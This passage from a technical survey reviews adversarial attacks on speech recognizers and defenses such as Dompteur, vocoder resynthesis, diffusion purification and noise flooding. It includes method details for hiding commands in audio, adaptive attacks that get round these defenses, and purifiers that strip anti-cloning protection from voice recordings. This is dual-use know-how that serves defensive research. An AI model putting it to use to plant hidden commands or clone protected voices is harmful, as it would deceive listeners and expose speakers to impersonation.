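The attack first finds a small perturbation by minimizing the recognition loss under a cap on the perturbation's size. It then removes the cap and minimizes the recognition loss plus α times the audibility penalty, raising α whenever the recognizer still outputs the target phrase. The resulting perturbation can be large overall but still hard to hear.

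The attack made Lingvo output the exact target sentence for all 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings tested. The listening study recruited 80 people online, three of whom were excluded for failing control questions. When participants heard one clip at a time, they reported noise in 23% of the attack's hidden examples, 19% of the clean recordings and 66% of the Carlini-Wagner examples.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, had already attacked Kaldi in a similar way. Their attack scales down the gradient in each time-frequency cell according to how much room remains under the hearing threshold. In a soundproofed chamber, 22 listeners transcribed original and attacked speech with the same error rate, 12.6%, and none picked up the hidden command. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Lp clipping*,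 later attacked DeepSpeech and Wav2Letter with an equalization-based method, and 80 of 100 participants judged its clips less noisy than those of an existing attack. The paper describes earlier psychoacoustic attacks as useless against recognizers trained end to end, but one of those attacks had worked on Lingvo, which is trained that way.

These attacks work because recognizers respond to sound that people cannot hear, so an obvious remedy is to remove that sound. Schönherr and colleagues tried this by converting their adversarial examples to MP3. The recognizer then transcribed neither the hidden command nor the original words correctly. They expected that training the network on MP3 audio would "only move the vulnerability into the perceptible region," which they considered a drawback. Three years later, three of these researchers helped develop Dompteur, which had that shift as its goal.

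### How Dompteur works

Eisenhofer and colleagues aim to confine adversarial perturbations to sound that people hear, a goal that can be called forced audibility. They reason that an audible attack loses much of its value. They do not try to prevent adversarial examples, arguing that nobody can do so completely because an attacker with full control of the input can always replace the recording with a spoken command. They assume that the attacker knows the model and the filter, and they set no limit on how loud the perturbation may be.

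The system processes a recording as follows:

1. A short-time Fourier transform gives the level S(n, k) of every cell, with n for the time window and k for the frequency.
2. The psychoacoustic model from the MPEG-1 standard gives a hearing threshold H(n, k) for the same cell.
3. The filter sets the cell to zero if S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ and leaves it unchanged otherwise.
4. A band-pass filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.
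5. The recognizer transcribes what remains.

The parameter Φ is a margin in decibels. At Φ = 0, the filter removes only what the model classifies as inaudible. At Φ = 12, it keeps only components more than 12 dB above the threshold, or about four times the threshold's amplitude. Any positive setting therefore removes some sound that people can hear.

Dompteur is a version of Kaldi trained from scratch on filtered speech, using about 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. This training distinguishes it from defenses that only compress the audio before passing it to an unchanged model. Unmodified Kaldi had a word error rate of 5.90% on normal speech and 8.74% on filtered speech, so it had been relying on parts of the signal that people don't hear. Dompteur's rate was 6.10% on filtered speech and only 6.33% with the psychoacoustic filter switched off. Detectors that resynthesize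 audio from mel or LPC features also use a compact description of speech, but they compare transcripts and don't change the recognizer.

The rule in step 3 tests the level of the whole cell, including the original sound, so it removes inaudible cells but lets through inaudible changes to audible ones. For the 60 dB tone, the threshold at 1,000 Hz is about 52 dB, and the filter keeps the cell. An attacker who adds a 45 dB component there stays below the threshold but can raise the cell's level by up to 1.4 dB or lower it by up to 1.7 dB, and the recognizer receives that change. The MPEG-1 model will give somewhat different thresholds, but the same reasoning applies. The filter therefore does not guarantee that the attacker's changes will be audible, so their audibility has to be measured.

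### The cost on ordinary speech

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested each version on 333 recordings, about 42 minutes of speech. The table gives word error rates in percent.

| Psychoacoustic filter | Full frequency range | 200–7,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 5.90 | 5.55 |
| Φ = 0 | 6.50 | 6.10 |
| Φ = 14 | 8.05 | 7.83 |

They trained three models per setting and reported the one that did best on the test recordings, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance. But removing audible sound clearly raises the error rate more than removing inaudible sound, which barely changes it. They recommend Φ of at least 12 against a white-box attacker. This raises the error rate by at least 1.82 points, roughly a third more errors than unmodified Kaldi makes. The tests used clean read speech, and the increase may well be larger for quiet or noisy recordings.

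### The adaptive attack

The adaptive attack extends the one by Schönherr and colleagues. At each step, it runs the recording through both filters, computes the loss for the target phrase, and sends the gradient back through the same mask, which leaves the gradient unchanged in the cells the filter kept and sets it to zero in those it removed.

Eisenhofer and colleagues used 50 recordings of about five seconds and the target "send secret financial report." They ran up to 2,000 steps at each of four step sizes (0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1) and kept the least noisy successful attack for each recording. They measured noise by the segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNRseg), which is the ratio of the original's energy to the perturbation's, calculated in decibels for each 16-millisecond segment and then averaged. Unlike relative loudness, SNRseg is higher when the perturbation is quieter. When it is below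 zero, the perturbation tends to carry more energy than the speech.

| System | Successes out of 50 | Mean SNRseg of successes | Quietest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, no hiding | 50 | 5.80 dB | 14.44 dB |
| Kaldi, with hiding | 37 | 8.71 dB | 18.50 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.36 dB | 10.63 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 | 0.85 dB | 8.31 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.71 dB | 5.53 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.14 dB | 3.23 dB |
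| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.62 dB | −13.56 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 13 | 2 | −13.71 dB | −11.73 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – | – |

*DOMPTEUR* reports a 24.33 dB increase in noise, the difference between an average of 8.71 dB over 37 successful attacks on Kaldi and −15.62 dB over two successful attacks at Φ = 12. Two recordings are too few for a reliable average. The result at Φ = 6 is based on 46 successful attacks, which needed about 10.5 dB more noise than attacks on Kaldi without hiding and 13.4 dB more than attacks on Kaldi with hiding.

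At Φ = 0, where the filter removes only inaudible cells, as the theory calls for, the attack worked on every recording with 2.4 dB more noise than the attack without hiding. Most of the protection comes from the margin, which deletes sound that people can hear. Ordinary band-pass filtering contributed little to the noise. With the psychoacoustic filter off, the mean SNRseg stayed between 7.3 and 8.5 dB for six narrower frequency bands, each tested on 20 recordings. However, cutting everything above 3,000 Hz reduced the attack's successes to 11 or 12 out of 20.

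### Why the failed attacks prove little

At Φ = 14, the attack found no adversarial example in 50 attempts, even with no limit on loudness. The recognizer still transcribed ordinary speech with an error rate of 7.83%, so it would very probably have transcribed the target phrase from a clear recording. The attack's failure therefore reflects a weak search at least as much as a strong defense.

On Kaldi without hiding, the attack succeeded on 49 or 50 recordings at every step size. Against Dompteur at Φ = 6, successes rose from 10 to 22, 42 and 43 as the step size increased. Eisenhofer and colleagues explain that small steps produce less noise, but the attack gets stuck more often. At the higher settings, the attacker may therefore have needed loud perturbations partly because only large, noisy steps made any progress.

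The mask could cause this because a cell just below the threshold has zero gradient, so the attack gets no signal that slightly more energy would bring the cell back. The perturbation can also raise the threshold around it, so that the filter erases some of the original words. This would help the attacker, but the gradient in the paper leaves it out too. According to the code repository, RUB-SysSec's *Dompteur*, the attack recomputes the hearing thresholds only after a block of optimization steps.

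A BPDA attack could use a gradual cutoff on the backward pass, so that cells near the threshold still have a nonzero gradient. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not report trying this. They ran the original hiding attack against Dompteur and it produced no adversarial examples, but it did not account for the filter. They describe no attack that both passes gradients through the filter and penalizes audible changes in the cells the filter keeps. Such an attack would directly test the gap in the filter's rule, and might succeed with less noise than the table suggests.

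The paper reports that the attack had converged by 2,000 steps, so it was not stopped too early, but it may have settled on a poor local solution. The paper also acknowledges that the attack might work at Φ = 14 with other recordings or target phrases, and calls for new attack strategies.

### Audible, noticed and understood

To check whether people hear the perturbations, Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 participants online. Each rated six sets of clips, two based on speech, two on music and two on birdsong. A set contained the original, a hidden attack on Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12, and a deliberately noisier version called the anchor. Participants scored each clip's sound quality from 0 to 100. The kind of clip explained about 77% of the variation in scores.

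That figure is weak evidence that listeners could hear the attacks on Dompteur, because the comparison includes the untouched original and the anchor, whose scores would differ widely even if nobody could hear the attacks. At Φ = 12, the perturbation in speech carries far more energy than the speech itself, so it is almost certainly audible. Audibility is less clear at Φ = 0 and Φ = 3, where every attack on speech succeeded, and a single test across all six kinds of clip does not settle it.

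The participants also had the original for comparison, which a victim would not. Qin and colleagues found that their hidden examples sounded about as clean as ordinary recordings when people heard them alone. When people heard one next to its original, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A side-by-side quality test therefore overstates how often someone would notice an attack in passing.

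Listeners can also notice an attack without understanding it. Yakura and Sakuma's listeners heard something odd in the music but no command. When Eisenhofer and colleagues tested Dompteur, they asked listeners about quality, not words. Forcing attacks to be audible falls well short of their more ambitious goal for later work, which is to force so much change that a listener would perceive the attacker's phrase itself.

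An attacker who can choose the recording has a further advantage, and Schönherr and colleagues had already recommended music or birdsong as carriers. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested 50 clips of each:

| System | Birdsong: successes | Birdsong: mean SNRseg | Music: successes | Music: mean SNRseg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, no hiding | 50 | 11.83 dB | 45 | 23.26 dB |
| Kaldi, with hiding | 5 | 17.76 dB | 3 | 28.06 dB |
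| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 9.58 dB | 50 | 26.35 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 31 | −2.15 dB | 45 | 16.03 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 5 | −12.25 dB | 3 | 1.94 dB |

On music at Φ = 0, the attack on Dompteur succeeded more often than the attack on Kaldi without hiding and was 3 dB quieter. At Φ = 6 it still succeeded on 45 of 50 clips, and the music typically had about 40 times the energy of the perturbation. Eisenhofer and colleagues caution that this ratio is higher for music because its volume varies more, and that the clips sounded about as distorted as the speech. The ratios for music and speech are therefore not directly comparable, but in each column Φ has to be well above zero before the defense hinders the attacker much.

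Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022), in *Disappeared Command*, reverse the usual order by first generating a sound that recognizers transcribe as the command, then using a psychoacoustic model to search for the music that best covers it. Without querying the target systems, they reached a success rate of 81.57% on commercial speech services, and 69.27% after adding the music. Most volunteers could not make out the command clearly even when they could adjust the volume. Xu and colleagues did not test Dompteur, but their attack does not require the sound to be inaudible, because the clip passes for music.

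Background noise creates a similar problem. The filter calculates thresholds from the recording that reaches the recognizer, but a person elsewhere in the room may be next to a television or a running tap. Sound that exceeds the threshold at the microphone can still be inaudible to that person.

Attacks played through a loudspeaker tend to be audible even without this defense. None of Qin and colleagues' hidden examples still worked after simulated room echoes. When they optimized for the echoes as well as for masking, about half succeeded, but participants heard noise in 83% of them, compared with 6% of clean clips. Eisenhofer and colleagues expect that a smaller Φ might be enough against over-the-air attacks, but they did not test this. Making attacks audible probably helps most when the attacker can submit a file directly and a person then listens to it.

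### Later work

The only published adaptive attacks on Dompteur appear to be those in the paper that introduced it. The paper describes the method as applicable to any recognizer and the filtering as needing little computation. However, the recognizer must be retrained, and the paper does not establish whether transfer learning could reduce the retraining required. There seems to be no published test on Whisper or another current recognizer, so it is unknown whether a model trained on far more varied speech would tolerate the same filtering.

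Researchers have also used the hearing threshold for purposes other than filtering. The survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) describes a defense by Mendes and colleagues that calculates the threshold with Qin and colleagues' method, then adds a perturbation to the input instead of removing anything. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) builds masking and simulated rooms into the attack from the start, whereas earlier methods added them in a second stage. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) protects people's recordings against voice synthesis by adding perturbations, with a masking penalty meant to keep them inaudible. Training a synthesis system on psychoacoustically filtered speech might therefore remove some of that protection.

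## Denoisers, speech enhancement and diffusion models

Denoisers are trained on examples of clean speech, unlike psychoacoustic filters, which follow a fixed model of hearing. In a defense called purification, a denoiser reconstructs each recording to resemble clean speech before the recognizer transcribes it.

### The frame-level autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the input from that list. MagNet, a defense for images, used an autoencoder to move adversarial inputs back toward the distribution of clean ones. Yang and colleagues tried the same approach on speech. Feeding in a whole recording at once had not worked, so they split each recording's spectral features into frames, passed the frames through the autoencoder and joined the results.

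The autoencoder failed as a defense even against attacks that did not account for it. With the autoencoder in place, the word error rate on attacked recordings was 99.4% on LibriSpeech and 76.5% on Common Voice, compared with 102.8% and 95.9% without it. On clean speech, it raised the error rate to 30.0% on LibriSpeech and from 27.5% to 57.6% on Common Voice. The paper gives the clean LibriSpeech rate without the autoencoder as 12.4%, but it also reports that the autoencoder multiplied errors by 9.84, which is consistent with the clean rate of 3.05% in its other results.

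For the single-command classifier, the autoencoder cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 8.2%, whereas rounding, median smoothing and downsampling had cut it to 2% to 3%. Yang and colleagues note that destroying the audio would lower the rate to about 10%, because the classifier would then pick among ten commands at random.

The likely cause is the training goal. An autoencoder learns to reproduce clean input with low average error, and losing a quiet consonant barely raises that average, even when the consonant determines which word the recognizer outputs. Training only on clean speech also never shows the network a perturbed input paired with its clean version, so the network discards whatever is hard to encode, which may not be the perturbation. The results fit this explanation, since the autoencoder preserved enough of clean LibriSpeech for the recognizer to get about seven words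 in ten right, but the perturbation still ruined nearly every word. Yang and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack on the autoencoder because the ordinary attack had already succeeded.

### Enhancement networks

Speech enhancement networks learn to remove noise by training on pairs of noisy and clean recordings. In *Characterizing Speech Adversarial Examples Using Self-Attention U-Net Enhancement* (2020), Yang, Qi and colleagues used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the signal through a series of layers and expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. They added attention gates, which let the network weigh earlier parts of the recording, and trained it on LibriSpeech mixed with 40 kinds of everyday noise.

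On everyday noise, the network raised the signal-to-noise ratio from −1.6 to 9.9 dB and the estimated listening quality (PESQ, maximum 4.5) from 1.97 to 2.88. On adversarial examples built to survive being played through a loudspeaker, the signal-to-noise ratio also rose, from −1.5 to 7.7 dB, but PESQ fell from 1.31 to 1.18, as did two measures of intelligibility. The network had removed a lot of energy without recovering the speech. These perturbations occupy 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, a range that also contains much of speech, so removing them may well have removed some of the speech too.

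Adding adversarial examples to the training raised PESQ to 2.78. Recognition improved as well, but the enhancement network deserves little of the credit:

| Recognizer | Word error rate, no enhancement | Word error rate, U-Net | Attack success, no enhancement | Attack success, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 85.9% | 66.1% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| DeepSpeech with adversarial training | 19.4% | 17.2% | 27.3% | 18.2% |

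Adversarial training cut the error rate by 66 points without any enhancement, and adding the U-Net cut it by another two. Yang, Qi and colleagues also consider an attacker who accounts for the enhancement network. Against this attacker, they aim only to increase the noise the attack needs.

### Resynthesis with a vocoder

A vocoder turns a compact description of speech back into sound. A vocoder defense computes the recording's mel spectrogram, discards the original waveform, and generates a new one from the spectrogram. This loses the phase of each frequency and the detail inside each mel band. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) describes such resynthesis as a way to discard adversarial content. But many recognizers take something very close to a mel spectrogram as input, so any perturbation that changes the spectrogram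 can carry over into the new recording.

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, tested a vocoder from a generative adversarial network as a defense. Such a vocoder is trained to produce speech that a second network, trained alongside it, can't distinguish from real speech. They put the vocoder in front of two recognizers, DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer model called Espresso, and attacked 100 LibriSpeech recordings in two ways. Projected gradient descent (PGD), run for seven steps within a bound ε, was used only to cause transcription errors. The masking-based attack by Qin and colleagues aimed to make the recognizer output a chosen phrase.

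The table gives word error rates in percent. The last column compares the output with the attacker's phrase, so a low number there means the attack succeeded.

| System | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.001 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | Hidden phrase: errors against true text | Hidden phrase: errors against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 10.9 | 46.4 | 97.5 | 102.4 | 5.1 |
| With vocoder | 14.1 | 16.0 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 101.8 |
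| With vocoder and noise in training | 17.0 | 31.4 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 102.4 |
| The same, vocoder attacked too | 17.5 | 44.2 | 76.7 | 97.6 | 93.0 |
| Espresso | 4.4 | 7.9 | 22.6 | 102.6 | 4.0 |
| With vocoder | 5.3 | 6.1 | 19.6 | 37.4 | 100.1 |
| With vocoder and noise in training | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 101.7 |

The vocoder completely removed the planted phrase and restored more than half of the true words when the attacker did not account for it, but performance on clean speech worsened by one to three points. The vocoder's artifacts caused problems for DeepSpeech 2. Retraining the model on resynthesized speech as well as noise lowered its error rate on clean speech from 17.0% to 11.3%.

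The vocoder is an ordinary neural network, so an adaptive attacker can compute exact gradients through it without BPDA. At ε = 0.001, the joint attack brought the error rate to 44%, about the same as for DeepSpeech 2 with no defense. At ε = 0.01, the defense still gave some protection. The hidden-phrase attack now made the system get almost every word wrong, but it did not produce the attacker's phrase.

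Żelasko and colleagues take the missing phrase as a sign that the vocoder can be a useful defense. But their search was short, with at most 100 steps in its first stage and 25 in its second. They did not report a longer search against the vocoder, even though the attack has to work against both the vocoder and the recognizer. They ran this joint attack only on DeepSpeech 2, because running it on Espresso took too much computation. Espresso's much better 15.8% was therefore measured against an attack that ignored the vocoder. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses* (2021) applies a similar vocoder and a denoising autoencoder to speaker recognition.

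### Denoisers trained on adversarial examples

A defender can train the denoiser on adversarial examples instead of ordinary noise. Joshi and colleagues proposed this for speech recognition in 2022, fine-tuning the denoiser on attacks against the whole system. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) re-created the method on a simpler task, recognizing the ten spoken digits.

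Conv-TasNet, a network originally designed to separate overlapping voices, was first trained as a denoiser on adversarial examples made against the classifier alone. The system was 98% accurate on clean digits, but its accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack was 13% after 10 steps and 1% after 70, because the denoiser had learned to remove perturbations aimed at an undefended classifier.

They then fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps on attacks against the denoiser and classifier together, which raised accuracy under the 70-step attack to 41% but lowered clean accuracy to 90%. DefenseGAN, another method borrowed from images, searches for the generator output that best matches the recording and classifies that instead. It did much worse, scoring 8% on clean digits, slightly below chance. Wu and colleagues were proposing a rival method and had less reason to tune these baselines. The gap between 13%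 and 1% also shows how much the number of attack steps matters in this kind of test.

### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained on random noise at many known levels. To defend against adversarial examples, the defender adds enough noise to the recording to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise.

Let β₁ to β_N be small constants that set how much noise each of N steps adds, and let ᾱₙ be the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₙ). After n steps, the recording x has become

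xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z

where z holds one random draw from a standard normal distribution for each sample. The formula gives the result directly, without running the steps one by one. The reverse process then goes back a step at a time:

xₙ₋₁ = (1/√(1 − βₙ)) · (xₙ − βₙ/√(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε_θ(xₙ, n)) + σₙ · z′

Here ε_θ is the trained network's estimate of the noise in xₙ, z′ is a fresh random draw, and σₙ sets how much new noise each step adds.

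A diffusion model that generates speech from scratch starts at step N, where the signal is almost all noise. Purification has to keep the words, so the defender adds noise only up to an early step n*, called the stopping time, and runs the reverse process from there. This shortened run is called the truncated reverse process.

For example, Wu and colleagues used 200 steps, with β rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, for a version of their defense that works on spectrograms. With the same schedule and audio samples that run from −1 to 1, √ᾱ is 0.9997 at n* = 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.024. A perturbation of 0.002 per sample therefore keeps almost its full size, but the noise is about 12 times larger.

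A detector that had the exact adversarial perturbation could still find it easily after the noise is added. If an attacker changes each of the 16,000 samples in a one-second clip by 0.002, the perturbation's total length (the square root of the summed squares) is 0.253, ten times the noise's standard deviation. The protection therefore depends on the reverse process, which has no access to the perturbation and fills in typical speech instead.

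Wu and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and adversarial recordings steadily more alike. The same argument applies to any two distributions, including recordings of "five" and recordings of "nine", so more noise removes the speech along with the perturbation. The theorem doesn't specify how much noise to add, so the defender has to determine that by measurement.

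### AudioPure on spoken digits

Wu and colleagues built AudioPure this way, using DiffWave, a pretrained model that works directly on the waveform. The settings that work for images left audible noise in the output, so the team matched the noise levels to those used to train DiffWave. The table gives accuracy in percent under a 10-step adaptive PGD attack, for different attack strengths and stopping times.

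| Attack strength | No purification | n* = 1 | n* = 2 | n* = 3 | n* = 5 | n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.002 | 3 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| ε = 0.004 | 0 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
| ε = 0.008 | 0 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| ε = 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

One diffusion step works best against the weakest attack but is useless against the strongest. Ten steps give nearly the same accuracy whatever the attacker does, but get about a third of the digits wrong. A defender has to choose the number of steps, n*, before knowing how loud the perturbation will be. Wu and colleagues chose three. With that setting, the attacker had to raise the perturbation's amplitude about eightfold (18 dB) to reduce accuracy from 89% to 53%.

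They compared AudioPure at n* = 3 with other defenses under longer attacks. They bounded the L∞ attack at ε = 0.002 and the L2 attack, which limits the perturbation's total length, at 0.253. The figures are again accuracies in percent.

| Defense | Clean | L∞, 10 steps | L∞, 100 steps | L2, 100 steps | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Median smoothing | 100 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
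| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 89 | 84 | 84 | 86 |
| The same method on spectrograms | 99 | 92 | 71 | 49 | – |

Adversarial training held up better than AudioPure against FAKEBOB, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from repeated queries. Purifying the spectrogram instead of the waveform gave the best result at 10 steps but a far worse one at 100, so a 10-step test alone would have favored the weaker design.

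Digits are an easy case because the classifier only has to choose among ten short words. On a test set of only 100 recordings of keywords of varying length, AudioPure was 91% accurate on clean audio and 61% accurate under the 10-step attack.

### How strong the attack on AudioPure was

Wu and colleagues passed gradients through the whole reverse process. The derivative of the noising formula is just the constant √ᾱ. For the reverse process they used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a companion equation and recomputes the intermediate recordings instead of storing them in memory. This is a much more serious attempt at an adaptive attack than BPDA with the identity.

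The adjoint method is exact only when the steps are very small. With three coarse steps, the recomputed recordings may differ from the real ones, which would make the gradient inaccurate. A large graphics card should have enough memory for three passes through the network on a one-second clip, so an attacker could probably store all the intermediate values and compute the exact gradient. If the two gradients agreed, the 84% would be considerably more convincing.

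Because the defense is random, Wu and colleagues also averaged gradients over several draws (EOT), but using more draws barely changed the accuracy. They ran PGD for up to 150 steps, and accuracy leveled off after about 70.

The table of stopping times comes from a weaker test, because the stronger attacks in it all ran for only 10 steps. At ε = 0.002, going from 10 to 70 steps lowered AudioPure's accuracy by five points. In the n* = 10 column, an eightfold increase in the attacker's amplitude lowers accuracy by only four points. The added noise may have swamped the perturbation, or the search may have been too short to use the extra amplitude.

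One transfer test is also weak evidence, because its adversarial examples often failed even against the undefended classifier. The attacker trained a substitute model on AudioPure's outputs at n* = 5 and crafted the examples against that substitute. AudioPure was 94% accurate on them, but the undefended classifier was still 58% accurate.

All of these attacks succeed if the recognizer outputs any wrong digit, so the results do not show how hard it would be to make it output a chosen phrase.

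### Longer recordings

Diffusion is slow, and its running time grows with the length of the recording and the number of steps. WavePurifier, which Guo, Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, extends the method from single words to longer utterances. It splits spectrograms into frequency bands and purifies them in a hierarchy, which takes three diffusion passes.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) re-implemented WavePurifier and compared it with purification at a single fixed strength. The task was to tell synthetic voices from real ones when attackers perturb a synthetic voice until it passes as real. WavePurifier did slightly worse than the simpler method on two detectors and slightly better on the third. These results are weak evidence about speech recognition, because a purifier can restore words well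 and still erase the faint traces of synthesis that a deepfake detector needs.

Their own method, DGAP, is meant to avoid relying on a single stopping time. It purifies each recording lightly and measures how much the detector's score changes. It purifies the recording strongly only if the change is large, which suggests an adversarial perturbation. The table gives equal error rates, the percentage of errors at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes and rejects real voices at the same rate. The ordinary attacks used 1,200 recordings and the adaptive attacks used 240, all at ε = 0.005.

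| Defense | AASIST, ordinary | AASIST, adaptive | RawGAT-ST, ordinary | RawGAT-ST, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 64.2 | 21.0 | 23.3 |
| Rounding | 4.1 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 20.0 |
| Diffusion, fixed strength | 9.2 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 14.2 |
| DGAP | 4.3 | 25.0 | 4.3 | 13.3 |

Against the AASIST detector, the adaptive attack nearly tripled the error rate of fixed-strength diffusion and multiplied DGAP's by six. Plain rounding withstood the attack better than either defense. DGAP flagged 93% of adversarial recordings when the attacker ignored it but only 33% under the adaptive attack, because the attacker kept the score shift just below the detection threshold.

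Kayhan and Yan judged gradients through the reverse process too computationally demanding, so this attack used BPDA with the identity approximation, with 20 steps and 8 random draws per step. They left WavePurifier out of the adaptive test because it required too much compute. They acknowledge that more steps or draws might make the attack stronger. The identity approximation can also make a defense look stronger than it is, as Prescott and colleagues found with neural codecs.

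The running times explain the shortcut. On one graphics card, DGAP's light and strong purification for AASIST together took about 48 seconds per recording. An attack with 20 steps and 8 draws runs the pipeline 160 times, which would take over two hours per recording if every run needed both purifications. An attacker with one target can wait that long, but a researcher testing hundreds of recordings usually cannot. Publications therefore tend to test slow defenses against weaker attacks than those defenses might face in use.

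### When the attacker does the purifying

When a perturbation protects a recording against voice cloning, as in *E2E-VGuard*, anyone who wants to clone the voice can try to remove the perturbation by purification. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three such protections, AntiFake, AttackVC and VoiceGuard, against six cloning models, using 25 LibriSpeech speakers with five sentences each.

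The paper that introduced PhonePuRe reports that existing purifiers remove much of the protection against voice cloning but also blur the speaker's identity, moving different people's voices closer together in the cloning model's internal representation. PhonePuRe therefore adds a second diffusion model that repairs the purified speech. This model is trained on pairs of clean recordings and their purified versions, so it needs no examples of protected speech. It also receives an average spectrogram for each speech sound in the transcript, on the assumption that a protection aimed at the voice leaves the words mostly intact.

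The table shows the percentage of cloned voices that a speaker verifier accepted as the real speaker, averaged over the cloning models. DualPure, another diffusion purifier, works on both the waveform and the spectrogram.

| Protection | Not purified | DualPure | WavePurifier | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 16.4 | 1.1 | 29.3 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| AttackVC | 10.8 | 8.6 | 50.5 | 77.7 | 86.1 |
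| VoiceGuard | 3.9 | 11.5 | 38.5 | 71.2 | 83.0 |

AudioPure, designed to defend a classifier, removed most of the protection that AttackVC and VoiceGuard gave. DualPure was worse than no purification against AntiFake, evidently because it removed the voice along with the perturbation. PhonePuRe's acceptance rate was 82% across all three protections. It fell to 65% without the repair stage and to 37% without the initial purification, so the initial purification contributed more. Twenty listeners also judged voices cloned from PhonePuRe's output to be closer to the real speaker than voices cloned from other purifiers' output.

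Fan and colleagues then tested protection designed to withstand purification, using AttackVC against one cloning model. One version treated the purifier as the identity function and averaged over up to 15 random draws. The other used adjoint gradients, but only through the first stage. With 15 draws, the verifier still accepted over 80% of the clones, compared with 93.5% when the protector ignored purification. Neither version passed gradients through the repair stage, and the researchers name memory use and vanishing or exploding gradients as the obstacles. A better optimizer might therefore protect voices better than these figures suggest.

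This is less reassuring for the speaker than for an ordinary attacker, because the speaker has to publish the protected recording first. The person cloning the voice can then try every available purifier, including ones invented years later. Testing a purifier against a protection designed without that purifier in mind is therefore close to the realistic case.

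## Added noise and randomized smoothing

Some defenses add noise to the recording, as diffusion purification does, but don't use a diffusion model to remove it. Slight noise breaks minimal adversarial examples but leaves ordinary speech recognizable, so a defender can flag a recording if added noise changes the model's output too easily, or transcribe noisy copies of every recording.

### Noise flooding

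Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, built a detector for classifiers that recognize single spoken words. It measures how much noise it takes to change the classifier's answer:

1. Classify the recording as it stands.
2. Draw a random whole number between −50 and 50 for every sample, add these numbers to the recording, and classify it again.
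3. If the answer has not changed, widen the range by 50 in each direction and try again with a fresh draw.
4. Stop when the answer changes or the range reaches a preset maximum. The size of the last range is the flooding score.

The detector treats a low score as a sign of attack and learns the threshold from examples. The defender can also filter the noise to one frequency band before adding it. Speech is concentrated at low frequencies, while adversarial perturbations spread over the whole range, so noise in different bands may reveal different things about a recording.

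Rajaratnam and Kalita made 1,800 adversarial examples with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients, and kept the 1,672 that fooled the classifier. The test set held 856 of those 1,672 and 900 ordinary recordings. Precision is the share of flagged recordings that were adversarial, and recall is the share of adversarial recordings that the detector flagged.

| Noise band | Precision | Recall |
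|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 89.8% | 93.1% |
| 0–2,000 Hz | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| 2,000–4,000 Hz | 88.3% | 92.5% |
| 4,000–6,000 Hz | 86.3% | 92.5% |
| 6,000–8,000 Hz | 82.0% | 91.5% |
| All five scores, combined by boosted decision trees | 91.8% | 93.5% |

Combining the scores helped only a little. The combined detector had an F1 score (which balances precision and recall) of 0.926, compared with 0.924 for an earlier ensemble that used compression, filtering and similar operations.

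The precision figures also depend on the test set, which was almost half adversarial. The combined detector raised about 72 false alarms on 900 ordinary recordings, or 8%. If one recording in a thousand were adversarial, only about one alarm in 85 would be correct.

Rajaratnam and Kalita did not run an adaptive attack, and they acknowledge that their results do not show security against one. Such an attack looks straightforward: the genetic algorithm could score each candidate on noisy copies and keep those whose label stays the same. It is unknown how much louder this would make the perturbation.

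The method is also hard to apply to full transcription. A one-word classifier's answer either changes or stays the same, but a little noise can change a letter in the transcript of a long, ordinary sentence.

### Noise in the logits

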